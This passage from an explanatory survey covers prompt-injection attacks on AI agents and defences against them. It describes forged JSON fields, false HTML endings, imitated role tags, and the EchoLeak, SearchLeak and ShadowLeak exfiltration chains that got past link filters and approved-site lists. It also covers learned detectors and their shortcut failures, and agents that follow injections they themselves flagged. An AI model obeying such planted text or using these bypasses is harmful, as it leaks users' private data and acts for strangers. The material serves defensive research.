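`{"guest": "Mara", "rating": 2, "comment": "The lobby sign said \"rating\": 5, which I doubt."}`

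A JSON parser finds three fields here, and the rating is 2. The backslashes make the inner quotation marks part of the comment, so no wording of the comment can turn the 5 into a rating. A language model reads the same characters as text. It will usually answer 2 as well, because it was trained on a lot of JSON, but it has to infer where the comment ends instead of applying a fixed rule, and a longer or stranger comment could lead it to the wrong answer.

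*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) measured how often this inference fails when an attacker exploits it. The attacks placed text that resembled new fields or records inside ordinary fields, in a form that a strict parser would treat as plain content. Across six models, they succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the time on JSON and 33.3 to 100 per cent on data describing web pages. Escaping the quotation marks, the standard fix in ordinary software, did not reliably stop them.

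These attacks don't need to give the model an instruction. The agent continues the user's task but relies on a false fact, such as the wrong author for a comment. In demonstrations on widely used coding agents, a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and the agent ran the command that the comment recommended. Defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions between 0 and 0.7 per cent let through up to 50 per cent of these attacks. Those defences separate instructions from data, but the true author and the false one are both data.

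Developers usually fix a parser mismatch by using the same parser for both the check and the action. They can't do that here because a model has no separate parser to share.

### False endings on phishing pages

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) reports the same weakness in language models that judge whether a web page is a phishing site. An attacker can put text in the page that resembles the end of the HTML document, followed by instructions. A browser applies the strict rules of HTML and treats this false ending as part of a comment or script, but a model may mistake it for the real end of the page and read the instructions as coming from the operator of the detection system.

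The researchers placed 25 messages in eight locations on imitation login pages for ten brands, for a total of 2,000 pages. They counted an attack as successful if the model did anything other than label the page as phishing, so refusals and malformed answers counted too. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
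| Simple prompt | 39.9 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 84.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 75.6 |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3 | 26.1 | 36.7 | 61.7 |

InjectDefuser, the researchers' defense, wraps the page in markers with an unpredictable identifier and tells the model to ignore any imitation markers inside. It also gives the model a list of each brand's real domains and checks that the answer has the right format.

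The researchers grouped the messages by aim, so the results don't isolate the effect of false endings or of the new markers. The most successful messages didn't need to imitate any markers. They claimed, for example, that the page belonged to a university's security training, and they worked on GPT-5 58.3 per cent of the time with the simple prompt. An attacker can't write the correct closing marker if it is unpredictable, but a false claim can work from inside the markers.

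Koide and colleagues also added messages to real phishing pages, where InjectDefuser cut the success rate from 52.0 to 8.9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 77.8 to 48.0 per cent for Llama 4. GPT-5 was easier to fool on these pages than on the imitation pages, while the other three models were somewhat harder to fool. InjectDefuser also raised Gemma 3's false-positive rate on 250 ordinary websites from 6.5 to 25.2 per cent. The researchers searched for phishing sites that already used such messages against language models and found no clear examples.

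### Imitated role tags

Role tags should be stronger than ordinary delimiters, because developers train models to rank instructions by them. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, the model's own earlier messages, and text from tools. A fixed layout called a chat template puts the tags into the prompt.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put imitation role tags into text that a tool returned, so that a stranger's instruction looked like a message from someone with more authority. Across six models with public chat templates, the average success rate rose from 5.18 per cent for plain-text instructions to 32.05 per cent with the tags on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent. When they used the tags to fake an earlier conversation in which the user seemed to have agreed to the action, the InjecAgent average reached 52.33 per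 cent.

The effect of imitated tags varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed none of the plain instructions but 57.3 per cent of those with imitated tags. Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between messages, went from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues suggest that clear, explicit tags lend more authority to an imitation. If so, the tags that help a model rank genuine messages also make forged ones more convincing to it.

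The attacker doesn't need the exact template. Tags from one model's template often worked on other models, especially those with similar templates, including commercial models whose templates are secret. The researchers also considered a filter that strips role tags from tool results. They randomly changed a tenth of the characters in the tags, which would defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. These attacks still worked better than plain-text ones, because a model can recognise a misspelled tag.

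The researchers tested delimiters, a warning about injected instructions, and a repetition of the user's request as defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Even with these in place, injections with imitated tags succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. The delimiters came from the simplest version of Spotlighting, so the result provides little evidence about its other versions, datamarking and encoding.

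### PromptSleuth's error rates

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested four prompt templates against a wider range of attacks. One template warned the model about injections, one repeated the user's request after the data, and two enclosed the data in delimiters or random characters. The benchmark's easy level used known attacks. The medium level added new ones, such as emotional appeals and instructions wrapped in JSON, and the hard level mixed several tasks in one prompt.

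The templates flagged no harmless prompts on the easy level. On the medium level, they flagged every harmless prompt and missed 88 to 99 per cent of attacks. On the hard level, they flagged 83 to 90 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 31 to 38 per cent of attacks.

These figures suggest a problem with the labels or the scoring, because a defence that had merely stopped working would flag harmful and harmless prompts at about the same rate. Instead, the templates flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones on both the medium and hard levels. On the medium level, reversing every verdict would have caught at least 88 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. Templates are also hard to test as detectors. A template only changes the prompt, so a researcher has to infer from the model's answer whether an injection was present, which Wang and colleagues themselves describe as extremely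 difficult to do reliably. The tests are therefore weak evidence about how often templates fail, and ChatInject's direct count of obeyed instructions is a better guide.

The same paper proposes a detector that doesn't depend on marks. A language model summarises the developer's task and each task in the user's prompt in a few words, then flags the prompt if any of these tasks are unrelated. With GPT-5-mini, the detector flagged less than 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts and missed less than 0.1 per cent of attacks on the paper's own benchmark. On AgentDojo, those rates were 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. The detector is less reliable when the two tasks are nearly the same, as when the user's task is to find the cheapest hotel and the injected task is to find the most expensive one.

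### Reserved tokens

The best reply to these results is that a developer can use delimiters that outside text can't produce. A language model receives text as tokens, numbered pieces that are often words or parts of words. A developer can reserve some numbers for the boundaries between sections and make sure that text from a document is never converted into them.

*StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from outside text in two steps. First, a program deletes the written forms of the reserved tokens from the outside text. It repeats this until none are left, because deleting one string can create another. For example, deleting "cat" once from "cacatt" leaves "cat". Second, the developers train the model on examples with instructions in both the prompt and the outside text, so that it learns to answer only the prompt.

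The first step guarantees that a stranger's document can no longer contain a real boundary. But it covers only exact tokens, and the misspelled tags in ChatInject still influenced models. StruQ also removes a common heading mark that attackers might use to imitate a boundary, but no list can cover everything a model might take for one. The remaining protection depends on training, which makes the model less likely to obey text on the wrong side of a boundary but does not rule this out.

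Training seems to help a good deal against injected instructions but much less against false data. Choi and colleagues report near-zero rates for injected instructions, which suggests that strong defences can work on known attacks, but the rate is 50 per cent when the attack imitates a field instead. Wang and colleagues also tested SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections. It missed between 49 and 87 per cent of attacks on three benchmarks, but they scored it as a detector, which is not its purpose.

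*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a system that parses JSON, filters each key and value separately, and then rebuilds the structure. This avoids the broken syntax that filtering the whole string sometimes causes. The model still reads the rebuilt JSON as text, so a misleading value that gets through the filter can still mislead it. For the most important fields, a developer can leave the model out. For example, if an agent may merge code only after a maintainer approves it, an ordinary program can read the author's name from the parsed record and decide whether to allow the merge.

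### EchoLeak and the link filter

Since some injections will succeed, developers also check what leaves the system. A model that can't send email can still leak data by writing a link. If the link's address includes a password, the website's owner receives it when someone opens the link. An image is worse, because a browser requests it automatically. Many products therefore remove outside links and images from a model's answers before displaying them.

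EchoLeak, also known as CVE-2025-32711, is the best-documented failure of such a filter. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs got past three safeguards with one email:

1. A learned detector looked for instructions to an AI system. The email's instructions seemed to address the employee who received it, and the detector let them through.
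2. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them.
3. The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load material, blocked images from unknown sites. One Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through it.

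The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Copilot's answer then contained an image whose address included private data, and the browser requested the image without the employee clicking anything.

The second failure comes from a grammar assumption like those in web firewalls. The filter defined links more narrowly than the software that displayed the answer. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, accordingly classes EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output, a category that also covers much older injection flaws. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, notes that similar leaks through links had already appeared in a dozen products.

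Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

### Restricting destinations

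A developer could repair the link filter by adding the missing notation, or by running the filter on the output of the same Markdown parser that displays the answer. The second is better, but both still depend on the filter finding every link. Allowing the browser to load images only from approved sites avoids this problem, because the restriction applies however the model wrote the link. Microsoft calls this kind of measure deterministic because it blocks a particular way of leaking data even when the injection succeeds.

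Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend blocking all destinations by default and allowing only those the product needs, with no wildcards that admit a whole family of sites. In their comparison of defences, they credit address lists, strict content security policies and controlled image servers with stopping the automatic leak. They do not credit marking untrusted text or checking the format of answers with stopping it. The comparison is theoretical, since they analysed published reports and ran no experiments.

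EchoLeak also shows that data can leak despite a list of approved sites. Microsoft had such a list, but it was safe only if requests to those sites ended there. An approved site that fetches addresses supplied by others can pass the data on, so a developer has to check what each site does as well as who owns it.

Microsoft's products had this problem again a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to get data out of Copilot, and Microsoft has since blocked it. This time the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Bing was the approved site that passed on the data, because its image search fetched pictures from outside addresses.

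SearchLeak also exposed an assumption about timing. Copilot displayed its answer while still writing it, but the filter that made HTML harmless ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it and reviewing every approved site that fetches URLs on request.

An image policy doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. Links that a user clicks need their own list or a warning that shows the full address. An agent with tools may be able to send data without writing a link. ShadowLeak was a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed by early August. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. A filter on the agent's answer would have had no link to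 remove. Limiting the browsing tool to approved sites would have blocked the visit, but an agent that researches questions on the open web needs to reach sites that nobody has approved in advance.

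## Learned detectors and the formats in their training data

An agent that reads sites nobody has approved needs a check on the pages themselves. Pattern rules catch familiar wording but miss most paraphrases, so developers often add a learned detector. The detector learns its format assumptions from training examples instead of written rules, and its developers may not know what those assumptions are.

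### From examples to a score

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, describes a typical way to build one. Akhi started with DeBERTa-v3-base, a fairly small language model, and 4,212 training prompts labelled benign or malicious. Training then works as follows:

1. The model turns the first 256 tokens of a prompt into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. A final layer turns the summary into two scores, one for each label.
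3. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it.
4. After two passes through the examples, the detector gives each new prompt the label with the higher score.

Akhi chose the 256-token limit, so that format assumption is easy to find. An instruction beyond the limit in a long document never reaches the detector. The other assumptions come from the training examples. Training strengthens any feature that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to attacks. If every malicious example were a web page and every harmless one a plain email, the detector could classify them all correctly by checking for HTML tags, which is an example of what researchers call shortcut learning.

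A general model that a developer prompts to act as a detector gets its assumptions from the prompt and from whatever it learned earlier.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Akhi tried to prevent two shortcuts. Harmless and malicious instructions both appeared inside and after a quoted document, so position was a weak clue to whether an instruction was malicious. Some harmless prompts, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language, also used words typical of attacks.

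The detector's accuracy still depended on which kinds of attack were in its training data. It labelled every prompt correctly in a random tenth of the training pool, but its accuracy was 75.5 per cent on a test set in which most attacks were of kinds it had never seen, mainly encoded text and instructions split into pieces. It caught only 18.2 per cent of the encoded attacks. ProtectAI v2, a published detector built on the same base model, caught all the encoded attacks but only about 80 per cent of the attacks in or after documents, where Akhi's detector missed none. Adding just 24 examples of the missing kinds raised performance on a related test from 66.7 to 96.5 per cent, but so few were enough only because Akhi knew which kinds were missing.

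*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar test with whole data sets. It measured AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same data sets. When Fomin left each data set out of training in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to get the label right, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6 per cent of the time. Shortcuts are therefore a likely explanation, but Fomin does not claim to have proved it, and removing the 14 shortcuts identified in the detector barely changed the result.

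*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes, small classifiers that read an agent's internal state after each tool result. In the standard test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations. They gave a simple classifier only seven numbers about the position in the conversation and the length of the text. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the real probes.

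They then tested the probes on two kinds of harmless input, clean twins (the same moment in the same task without the injection) and look-alikes (harmless notices in the attack's formatting). At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80 per cent of the twins and 98 per cent of the look-alikes. After the researchers added examples of both to the training data and switched to a slightly different classifier, the figures fell to 17 and 11 per cent. Changing the classifier alone made much less difference. A text filter based on word frequencies had also learned the formatting shortcut, and the new data cut its false alarms on look-alikes from 81 to 4 per cent.

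The repair only partly carried over to other formats. When the harmless notices had a to-do label or an imitation system tag instead, the retrained probes still flagged 49 per cent of them. In applications not in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained probes caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95 per cent for the standard probes.

### Pairs of attacked and clean pages

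*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) applies the idea of clean twins to web pages. It contains 38,675 pairs, each with an attacked page and the same page without the injection. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The researchers, some of them from Perplexity, took 32,187 of the injections from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 came from an earlier benchmark.

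To find the live injections, the researchers started with about 1.15 million pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 patterns. Three models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six judgments were that it was an injection. To protect privacy, another model rewrote everything on these pages except the injection.

Pairing matters because web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text. If the attacked pages were mostly forum posts and the clean ones mostly news, a detector could learn to tell forums from news. Both pages in a pair have the same topic, layout and buttons, so the detector cannot use any of these to tell which page was attacked.

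The training loss for the detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, uses the pairs directly:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean counterpart, and f is the detector's score, which can be any real number. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label. It equals ln(1 + e^(−f)) for the attacked page and ln(1 + e^f) for the clean page, so it is small when the detector gives the attacked page a high score and the clean page a low one. The factor of ½ averages the two losses.

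The last term compares the two pages' scores. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that is close to zero when z is well below zero and rises steadily when z is positive. The term stays small only if the attacked page outscores its twin by well over the margin m. The weight λ sets how much the term counts. For the text detector, the researchers used m = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. The table shows the calculation for two invented pairs.

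| What the detector reacts to | Score, attacked page | Score, clean page | Classification terms | Pair term, weighted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injection | 2 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| The page around it | 2 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 1.68 |

In the second row, the detector labels the attacked page correctly, but mostly because of material that the clean page also contains, and the loss is six times as high. The classification terms are still necessary because in real use the detector sees one page, without the other version to compare it with. For example, scores of 5 and 3 would satisfy the margin, but the detector would flag both pages.

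Pairing can't remove a shortcut that lies in the injection itself. The injections are original web text, while a model wrote the prose around them, so a detector could learn to look for a passage in a different style. A clean page with a harmless original passage in the same place would test for this, much as the look-alikes do for probes. The page selection also excluded attacks that both the first classifier and the patterns missed.

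### Results by view

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for the three text views and one for screenshots. The text detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the score for the page. The researchers set a separate threshold for each view. They compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 general models and other detectors on 9,175 pairs kept out of training. The table shows F1 and false-positive rate (FPR), both in per cent, for four of the systems.

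| Detector | HTML F1 | HTML FPR | Markdown F1 | Markdown FPR | Tree F1 | Tree FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35 | 93.26 | 7.40 | 92.98 | 5.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32 | 91.30 | 15.10 | 91.55 | 13.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71 | 90.07 | 19.18 | 90.74 | 17.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03 | 84.89 | 3.77 | 84.44 | 4.84 |

The small detector has the highest F1 in every view, and it costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But its recall, which can be worked out from the published accuracy, drops outside HTML. BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98 per cent of attacks in HTML, 94 per cent in Markdown and 92 per cent in accessibility trees, while GPT-6 Astra caught 96 or 97 per cent in all three. So outside HTML, the small detector misses more attacks than GPT-6 Astra, and its higher F1 comes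 from raising fewer false alarms.

If 100 of 10,000 Markdown pages contained attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch 94 of them and flag about 730 clean pages, while GPT-6 Astra would catch 97 and flag about 1,500. Stricter thresholds lower BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate to around 1 per cent in each format. Recall then barely drops in HTML, but it falls to about 84 per cent in Markdown and about 83 per cent in accessibility trees.

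The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, which trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the general models had only a prompt. Its lead in HTML also needs explaining, because GPT-6 Astra did equally well in all three views and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in HTML. The trained detector may have learned to use real evidence in the markup that the general models don't use. It may also have learned to detect traces that the researchers left when they inserted the injections into the rewritten pages. A test on untouched live pages could distinguish between these explanations.

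Extraction is unlikely to explain much of the difference between views, because the researchers checked that each injection appeared in all four. However, the collection lists 246 injections in HTML comments, which should not appear in a screenshot, so either the check or the labels were imperfect. Recall in Markdown dropped by 14 to 16 points for three kinds of attack, including attempts to give the agent a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions, which a detector can recognize with less context.

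Some models caught different attacks in different views. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.7 per cent of attacks in its best text view, and 87.7 per cent when a flag in any of the three views counted. Checking every view would also combine the false alarms, which ranged from 15 to 35 per cent per view for this model.

Screenshots changed the results more. The BrowseSafe-Guard detector for images had an F1 of 93.32, close to the text detector's scores on Markdown and trees. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 in its best text view to 37.53 on screenshots. A developer who tested that model on text and then switched the agent to screenshots would lose much of the protection.

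### Recognising an injection and following it

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it while working, so this ability may not be enough to replace a separate detector. The same study tested 15 models, each of which judged the Markdown version of a page in one call and carried out a user's task on that page in another. In 8,182 of the 11,035 cases (74 per cent) where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in the classification call.

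Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7 per cent of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 per cent. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format, so these are not rates of completed attacks. The agents were also told to finish the task without asking for confirmation. The rates still differ widely between models, and a model's score as a detector does not predict its rate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also describes models that identified an injection without neutralising it.

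The likely reason is that a classification prompt instructs the model to look for manipulation, whereas a task prompt instructs it to get something done with the page. Running the detector as a separate step, and blocking the page before the agent reads it, avoids relying on the model to notice manipulation while it works on the task.

### Attacks without instructions

Most injection detectors learn from examples that contain commands to a model. The text half of WAInjectBench, by Liu and colleagues, includes attacks that contain no command. Some give a false price for a product, and others label an added form field as the right place for an address. An agent that relies on this information may buy the wrong item or hand over personal data.

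Three of the five text detectors caught nearly all of the added fields that contained explicit instructions, but none of the five caught any of the 186 fields without them. Only Meta's PromptGuard caught any of the 204 image captions without explicit instructions, flagging 17. Together, the detectors caught about 4 per cent of the attacks without explicit instructions.

DataSentinel misses false prices because it tests whether a passage contains instructions that a model will follow. It prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the passage. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed an instruction in the passage. A false price contains no instruction, so the model repeats the word and the passage passes. PromptArmor prompts GPT-4o for a verdict, but nothing in a sentence about a price shows that the price is wrong. Comparing the caption with the shop's own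 price record would supply that information, while more training examples would not.

Liu and colleagues also retrained a simple detector on one kind of attack at a time. After training on half of the malicious forum posts, it caught 90 per cent of the other half but no attacks of any other kind. Its false-positive rate was zero throughout, so a developer who looked only at forum posts and false positives would have thought it excellent.

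### Training on some media and testing on others

Detectors that look for harmful requests instead of injected instructions provide evidence on transfer between media. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to judge text, images, video and audio. They collected more than 210,000 examples and had larger models write an explanation for each label. They then trained the detector to produce the label, the type of harm and the explanation together.

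The transfer test left each medium out of the training data in turn. The table shows F1 on each medium with and without training examples from that medium.

| Medium tested | In training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Published average | 81.8 | 79.4 |

The published averages don't match the means of the rows, which are 77.5 and 75.8, but the loss is small either way. The run that left out text lowered the average for detectors that had trained on audio, because one of the two audio tests is a written test read aloud by software, and text provided the most useful training examples for it.

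This is good evidence that a detector can apply what it learned from one medium to another. However, the base model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four media before the safety training. A text-only detector lacks that ability, and the guards that let every image request through in the test by Zhang, Guan and colleagues could not have benefited in the same way. The left-out test also used familiar kinds of benchmark, and results on other collections varied more.

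*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. It combines 37 sources into about 184,000 examples and evaluates 15 systems, including OmniGuard. For each combination of media, the table shows the average recall on harmful requests across all the systems that accept that combination, and the recall of the larger OmniGuard model.

| Media in the request | Average | OmniGuard-7B |
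|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Image | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Audio | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text and image | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Text and video | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Text, image and audio | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Text, video and audio | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Video alone was by far the hardest format, even for OmniGuard, which had trained on video. The average recall of 0.42 overstates how well the 13 systems did, because two of them caught nearly everything but also flagged at least half of a set of blank videos. Without those two, the average is 0.31. Recall was much higher when video came with text and speech, perhaps because more of the request was in the words.

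Combining media can also make detection harder. OmniGuard caught 86 per cent of text requests and 93 per cent of image requests, but 44 per cent of requests that combined the two. Some harmful meanings exist only in the combination, so testing each medium separately would not show whether a detector catches them. On a set where a harmless sentence and a harmless picture together convey something dangerous, average recall was 0.39.

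### False alarms caused by wording

Wang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts. They paired harmless images from a general benchmark with instructions whose wording often appears in attacks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the picture. In another test, they replaced harmful images with blank ones. The table shows the percentage of inputs in each test that each of six systems flagged as unsafe.

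| System | Ordinary image questions | Attack-like wording | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 12 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B after safety training | 0 | 47 | 49 |
| MultiGuard | 0 | 84 | 79 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3 | 3 | 0 |

MultiGuard made no mistakes on ordinary questions, so it would have scored perfectly on a standard test of false alarms. But it flagged 84 per cent of harmless requests whose wording resembled an attack, and 79 per cent of such requests when the image was blank. Its verdicts evidently depended much more on the text than on the image.

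Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on examples from their own collection, which raised its average score on jailbreaks from 67.7 to 88.9 and removed its false alarms on ordinary questions. As the two rows for the model show, the training also made it much more likely to flag harmless requests that resembled its training attacks. OmniGuard avoided these false alarms, but it also missed most of the harmful requests that combined text and images, so it may have avoided some false alarms only because it is less likely to flag such requests in general.

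### Testing for an assumption nobody wrote

A developer can read a rule and see that it searches only HTML comments, but a trained detector's format assumptions aren't written in its code. An unfamiliar format may also lower the detector's recall by a few points instead of stopping it from working. The practical way to find these assumptions is to change one property of the input at a time and measure the effect.

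*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test of whether a detector responds to content or structure. The test presents the same instructions alone and inside a fixed set of documents, with harmful or harmless wording. A detector should change its verdict with the wording if it responds to content, and with the document if it responds to structure. The most revealing case is a politely worded instruction inside a document, because it is a real injection with no harmful vocabulary. In the same study, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 1 per cent of jailbreaks and 53 per cent of direct injections at one fixed threshold.

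Other tests keep the content the same and change only the field names or labels attached to it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* removed the field names from tool results in YAML, a plain-text data format, and left the values. This cut the false-positive rate of the detector PIGuard from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, with almost the same recall. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of its input. Labelling tool results correctly, instead of as "other", cut its false-positive rate on one benchmark from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent.

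Such changes are easy to make, but they mainly shift the scores. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3 per cent of the injections in the YAML test when its threshold limited false alarms to 1 per cent. To know whether a detector suits a product, a developer therefore has to measure recall and false alarms together, on attacked and clean versions of the same material, in every format the product accepts.

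## Rules and learned defences compared and combined

In July 2026, *CrackedPDFs* reported how fixed rules and learned detectors performed on the same 2,919 PDFs. A third of the files, 973, contained a hidden instruction. The rest were clean originals and harmless matched copies from the same source documents, included so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising traces of how the files were made.

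| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard on extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression on file structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Decision trees on file structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and text | 0.960 |
| Word frequencies in extracted text | 1.000 |

A detector that flagged every file would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, and so an F1 of 0.5. PromptGuard, Meta's learned classifier, scored lower because it found only 25 per cent of the attacks, although its F1 implies that about 86 per cent of its flags were correct. The fixed rules beat PromptGuard and came close to the better of the two models trained on structure alone, so the results don't support a general ranking of rules and learned detectors.

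The hybrid is a learned model that uses both signs in the drawing commands, such as invisible or off-page text, and the words that extraction recovers. It found 971 of the 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. Its published accuracy on the matched copies implies that at least 77 of these false alarms were on those copies. It therefore flagged about 8 per cent of the copies and almost none of the clean originals, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test whose only harmless files were clean originals.

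The score of 1.000 came from the benchmark's fixed markers, which the researchers had wrapped around each hidden instruction so that they could check it was in the file. An audit found pieces of these markers among the words that the frequency model relied on most. A real attacker wouldn't include them, so the researchers did not treat the score as evidence. They removed the markers from the text before giving it to the hybrid.

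They also left whole families of attacks out of the hybrid's training data. It still did well on several of them but failed on instructions hidden as acrostics, where it scored the attacked file above its matched copy only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It ranked every pair correctly for another family, which hid the message in tiny glyphs, but its F1 was low, which suggests that a threshold suited to familiar attacks was wrong for this one.

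The benchmark's files are all synthetic one-page documents from 14 templates, with no scans and no attackers who respond to the detector. The benchmark is good evidence that a detector benefits from a PDF's structure, which text extraction discards, but weak evidence of how well the hybrid would do on a company's mail.

### One attacked page in a thousand

Attacks are much rarer in most real traffic than in these test files. If p is the share of pages with an attack, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

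precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 pages, of which 100 contain an attack and a detector catches 95.

| False-positive rate | Clean pages flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 13,986 | about 1 in 150 |
| 1.35% | 1,349 | about 1 in 15 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The first two rates are close to those of GPT-6 Astra and the small BrowseSafe++ detector on HTML pages. PhantomLint's rate on conference papers was just under 0.1 per cent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found at least 8 attacked pages in a million on the open web. At that frequency, a false-positive rate of 1.35 per cent could mean that only about 1 flag in 1,800 is correct.

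Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the agent can't use any flagged page, a rate of 1.35 per cent means it loses about 1 page in 70. If a flag only starts a slower check, as with the static PDF scanner, most false alarms add a delay of a few seconds.

Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose both have a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.35 per cent, and their errors are independent. Together they would flag 90 per cent of attacks and 0.018 per cent of clean pages, and about five in six flags would be correct. In practice their errors will overlap, because an article that quotes an injection can trigger both a pattern and a classifier. Acting on a flag from either detector would catch more attacks than using one alone, but would nearly double the false alarms.

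### Speed, explanations and upkeep

Pattern rules take milliseconds, while most published defences add noticeable computation. In a survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that 33 of 41 defences need extra computation, including 18 that rely heavily on an additional language model. They also timed eight defences on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The agent took about three times as long with Task Shield, which uses a model to check whether each action serves the user's task, while delimiters made little difference. With Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of permissions, the agent took 21 per cent less time than with no defence, but only because Progent refused many tasks early.

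Learned detectors can be fast and inexpensive. The BrowseSafe++ detector costs far less to run than the leading general models, so the largest cost differences are between small programs, whether rule-based or learned, and models that generate written reasoning before giving a verdict.

Rule-based verdicts are easier to explain, since a filter can report which pattern matched and where. A language model can write a reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what determined the verdict.

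When a new attack appears, an engineer can add a pattern within minutes and run it on old traffic to see what else it matches. Updating a trained detector requires new examples and another round of training, which can change how it classifies unrelated inputs. The extra work may still be worthwhile, since Akhi's 24 added examples taught a detector to recognise kinds of attack that would otherwise have needed many patterns.

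When a new format breaks a rule completely, a developer can discover the failure with a single test file. A learned detector may lose only some of its recall on the new format. To find a partial loss, the developer needs a set of attacked and clean files in that format, and may not have one when the product starts accepting the format.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

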